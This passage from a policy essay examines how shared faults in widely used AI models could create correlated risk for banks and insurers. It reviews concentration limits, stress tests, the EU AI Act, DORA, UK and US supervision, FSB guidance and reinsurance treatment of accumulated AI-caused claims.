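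There is an economic case for such a rule. Nagaraj and Lee argue that companies spend too little on prevention when problems can spread, because much of the benefit goes to others, and that the shortfall grows the further problems can spread. But nobody could verify that a model met the target, because showing with 95% confidence that its annual risk is below 0.0625% would take about 4,800 years of fault-free use, added up across comparable models.

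A closer equivalent to a bank's capital requirement would be to require more testing and a slower release as a model's share grew, which would reduce the chance of a fault and the number of deployers exposed to it. Capital itself would be the wrong thing to require, because it absorbs a bank's losses but doesn't stop a model's fault from reaching deployers. A fee on popular models would push some deployers towards rivals. That could leave them with a less safe model, and would make it harder for the leading developer to recover the cost of training.

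International banking rules also normally limit a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of its core capital. A regulator could similarly forbid a bank to run more than a quarter of its loan decisions on one model. A fault in one model would then do about a quarter of the harm it would have done if the bank had used that model for every decision, and the bank might survive it. But every bank would have to pay for and check four models, and would suffer from a fault in any of them. The limit would also achieve little if the models shared the fault.

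### System-wide stress tests

Regulators can use a stress test to find which term of the risk to work on, though the test doesn't change any term itself. They might ask every large bank what would happen if a certain model gave slightly bad credit advice for six weeks. Testing the banks together matters because forty of them could name the same backup model, and each would pass if tested alone even though the backup might not be able to serve all forty.

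Trout and colleagues want such scenarios to include estimates of the largest probable loss and of losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, as insurers' scenarios for cyberattacks already do. They say nobody systematically tracks basic figures such as the share of deployed agents that depend on the same three model providers.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest estimating the risk in two ways and comparing the answers. One estimate, R, adds up what the agents could do and what would contain them. The other predicts R from a few things a supervisor can observe, x, such as how many agents share a model and how long they act without a human check. The variation in R then divides into two parts:

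$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)\big]$$

The observations account for part of the variation and miss the rest. In a simulation, they accounted for 95% of it when they covered every important source of risk, and 53% when one source was hidden. If the observations missed a large share, a supervisor would have reason to look for a missing dependency.

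The method needs recorded incidents to fit the prediction, and there are very few. For now, supervisors would mostly be comparing one set of assumptions with another. They can also test only for faults they think of, which probably excludes some of the most dangerous ones.

### What authorities have done

The EU's AI Act is the existing measure that comes closest to addressing correlated misbehaviour. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines to cover serious harm that can spread at scale through the supply chain. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this category. Since August 2025 these developers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A voluntary code of practice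 for complying with the Act lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess.

These duties mainly lower the chance of a fault. The Act doesn't limit how many deployers may depend on one model. Trout and colleagues also note that much of the information in incident reports will be available only to regulators. An insurer or deployer may therefore not learn that others have had the same problem.

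In finance, a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), lets supervisors oversee technology companies that many financial firms depend on. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks can buy AI models through those clouds, so supervisors can examine part of how a model reaches a bank, but probably not how its developer trained it.

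Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025 and lets the Treasury choose which companies to bring under supervision. A year later the Treasury had chosen none, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026. Rodríguez Fernández wrote in June 2026 that no banking regulator directly supervised the leading AI developers, and proposed designating them under a system like DORA's.

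Designation would help most with outages and cyberattacks, the main concern of both regimes. Their rules are about whether a service can withstand disruption, so they apply less easily to a model that stays online but approves bad loans.

American bank regulators have guidance on models that give wrong answers, but the version they issued in April 2026 explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Rodríguez Fernández. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman defended the narrower scope, saying the guidance now covers traditional models and basic AI. The kind of rule best suited to misbehaviour therefore does not cover the models most likely to cause it on a large scale.

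The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can't impose rules, but in June 2026 it proposed twelve practices for financial firms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which it calls a menu and not a standard. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the final version, released in October, also has twelve. The June draft covers testing an AI system's performance and having people oversee it, which could catch misbehaviour at one firm. It also covers cyberattacks, dependence on a few suppliers and keeping a business running when a supplier fails. However, a firm could follow all twelve practices without learning that other firms' systems had the same fault.

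On 31 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI. According to an FSB press release (2026), the most immediate concern was cyber risk. Bailey called for models to be released safely and responsibly, and for critical technology suppliers to be resilient. Martin quotes him as telling firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". That describes a common shock, but "disruption" suggests systems that stop working or come under attack.

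Supervisors who wait for evidence of misbehaviour may also act too late. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that reviewing firms' past conduct is an ineffective way to control the risks of autonomous AI, and that regulators' rules need to cover developers as well as the firms that use their models.

### One fault, thousands of insurance claims

Fire insurance works because 1,000 restaurants seldom burn down on the same night. A shared AI fault could produce 1,000 claims at once, a risk insurers call accumulation. Trout and colleagues examine this problem in a July 2026 paper on insuring AI agents. The lead author's employer develops a safety standard for such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the market it hopes to create.

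The paper finds that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies that never mention AI, and that insurers neither see this risk nor price it. Insurers have begun to exclude it. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them remove generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but only up to about $50 million, and the largest deployments will need ten or a hundred times that.

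For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure in the underlying model. This protects insurers from the shared fault but leaves deployers uninsured against the risk they can do least about. The exclusion may also be hard to enforce, because without good records it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from the way a deployer set it up. A claim could then turn into a long dispute about the cause.

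Insurers also have to decide whether many claims from one fault count as one event. Suppose an insurer faces 1,000 claims of $1 million each, and has bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) that pays for losses above $50 million per event. If the claims are one event, the insurer pays $50 million and the reinsurer pays $950 million. If they are 1,000 events, none reaches $50 million and the insurer pays the full $1 billion. After 11 September 2001, courts had to decide whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, and billions of dollars depended on the answer. Trout and colleagues suggest settling the question in the contract, for example by stating whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

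Trout and colleagues also give reasons to think that the accumulation is smaller than market shares suggest. Each major provider offers several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower reasoning ones, which fail in different ways. If a provider serves 40% of deployers through four equally popular families, a fault in one family reaches 10% of deployers. Backups with other providers should help too, at least with outages. But Trout and colleagues don't measure how independent the families are, and a fault from training data or methods that all four share could still reach 40%.

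Insurance mostly moves losses from one company to another, but it can reduce them if insurers charge less to deployers that limit what their agents can do. Fire insurers influenced safety in a similar way when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. An insurer that excludes shared faults from its coverage has less reason to reward precautions against them, because it won't pay for the damage.

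For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a fund owned jointly by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. They fear that insurers might otherwise withdraw after a disaster, as they did from terrorism cover after 2001, when building projects stalled and airlines couldn't fly. In their worst case, a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. However, developers and deployers that expect a government rescue have less reason to be careful. A government could reduce that problem by covering only models that developers release in stages and deployers that require approval before irreversible actions.
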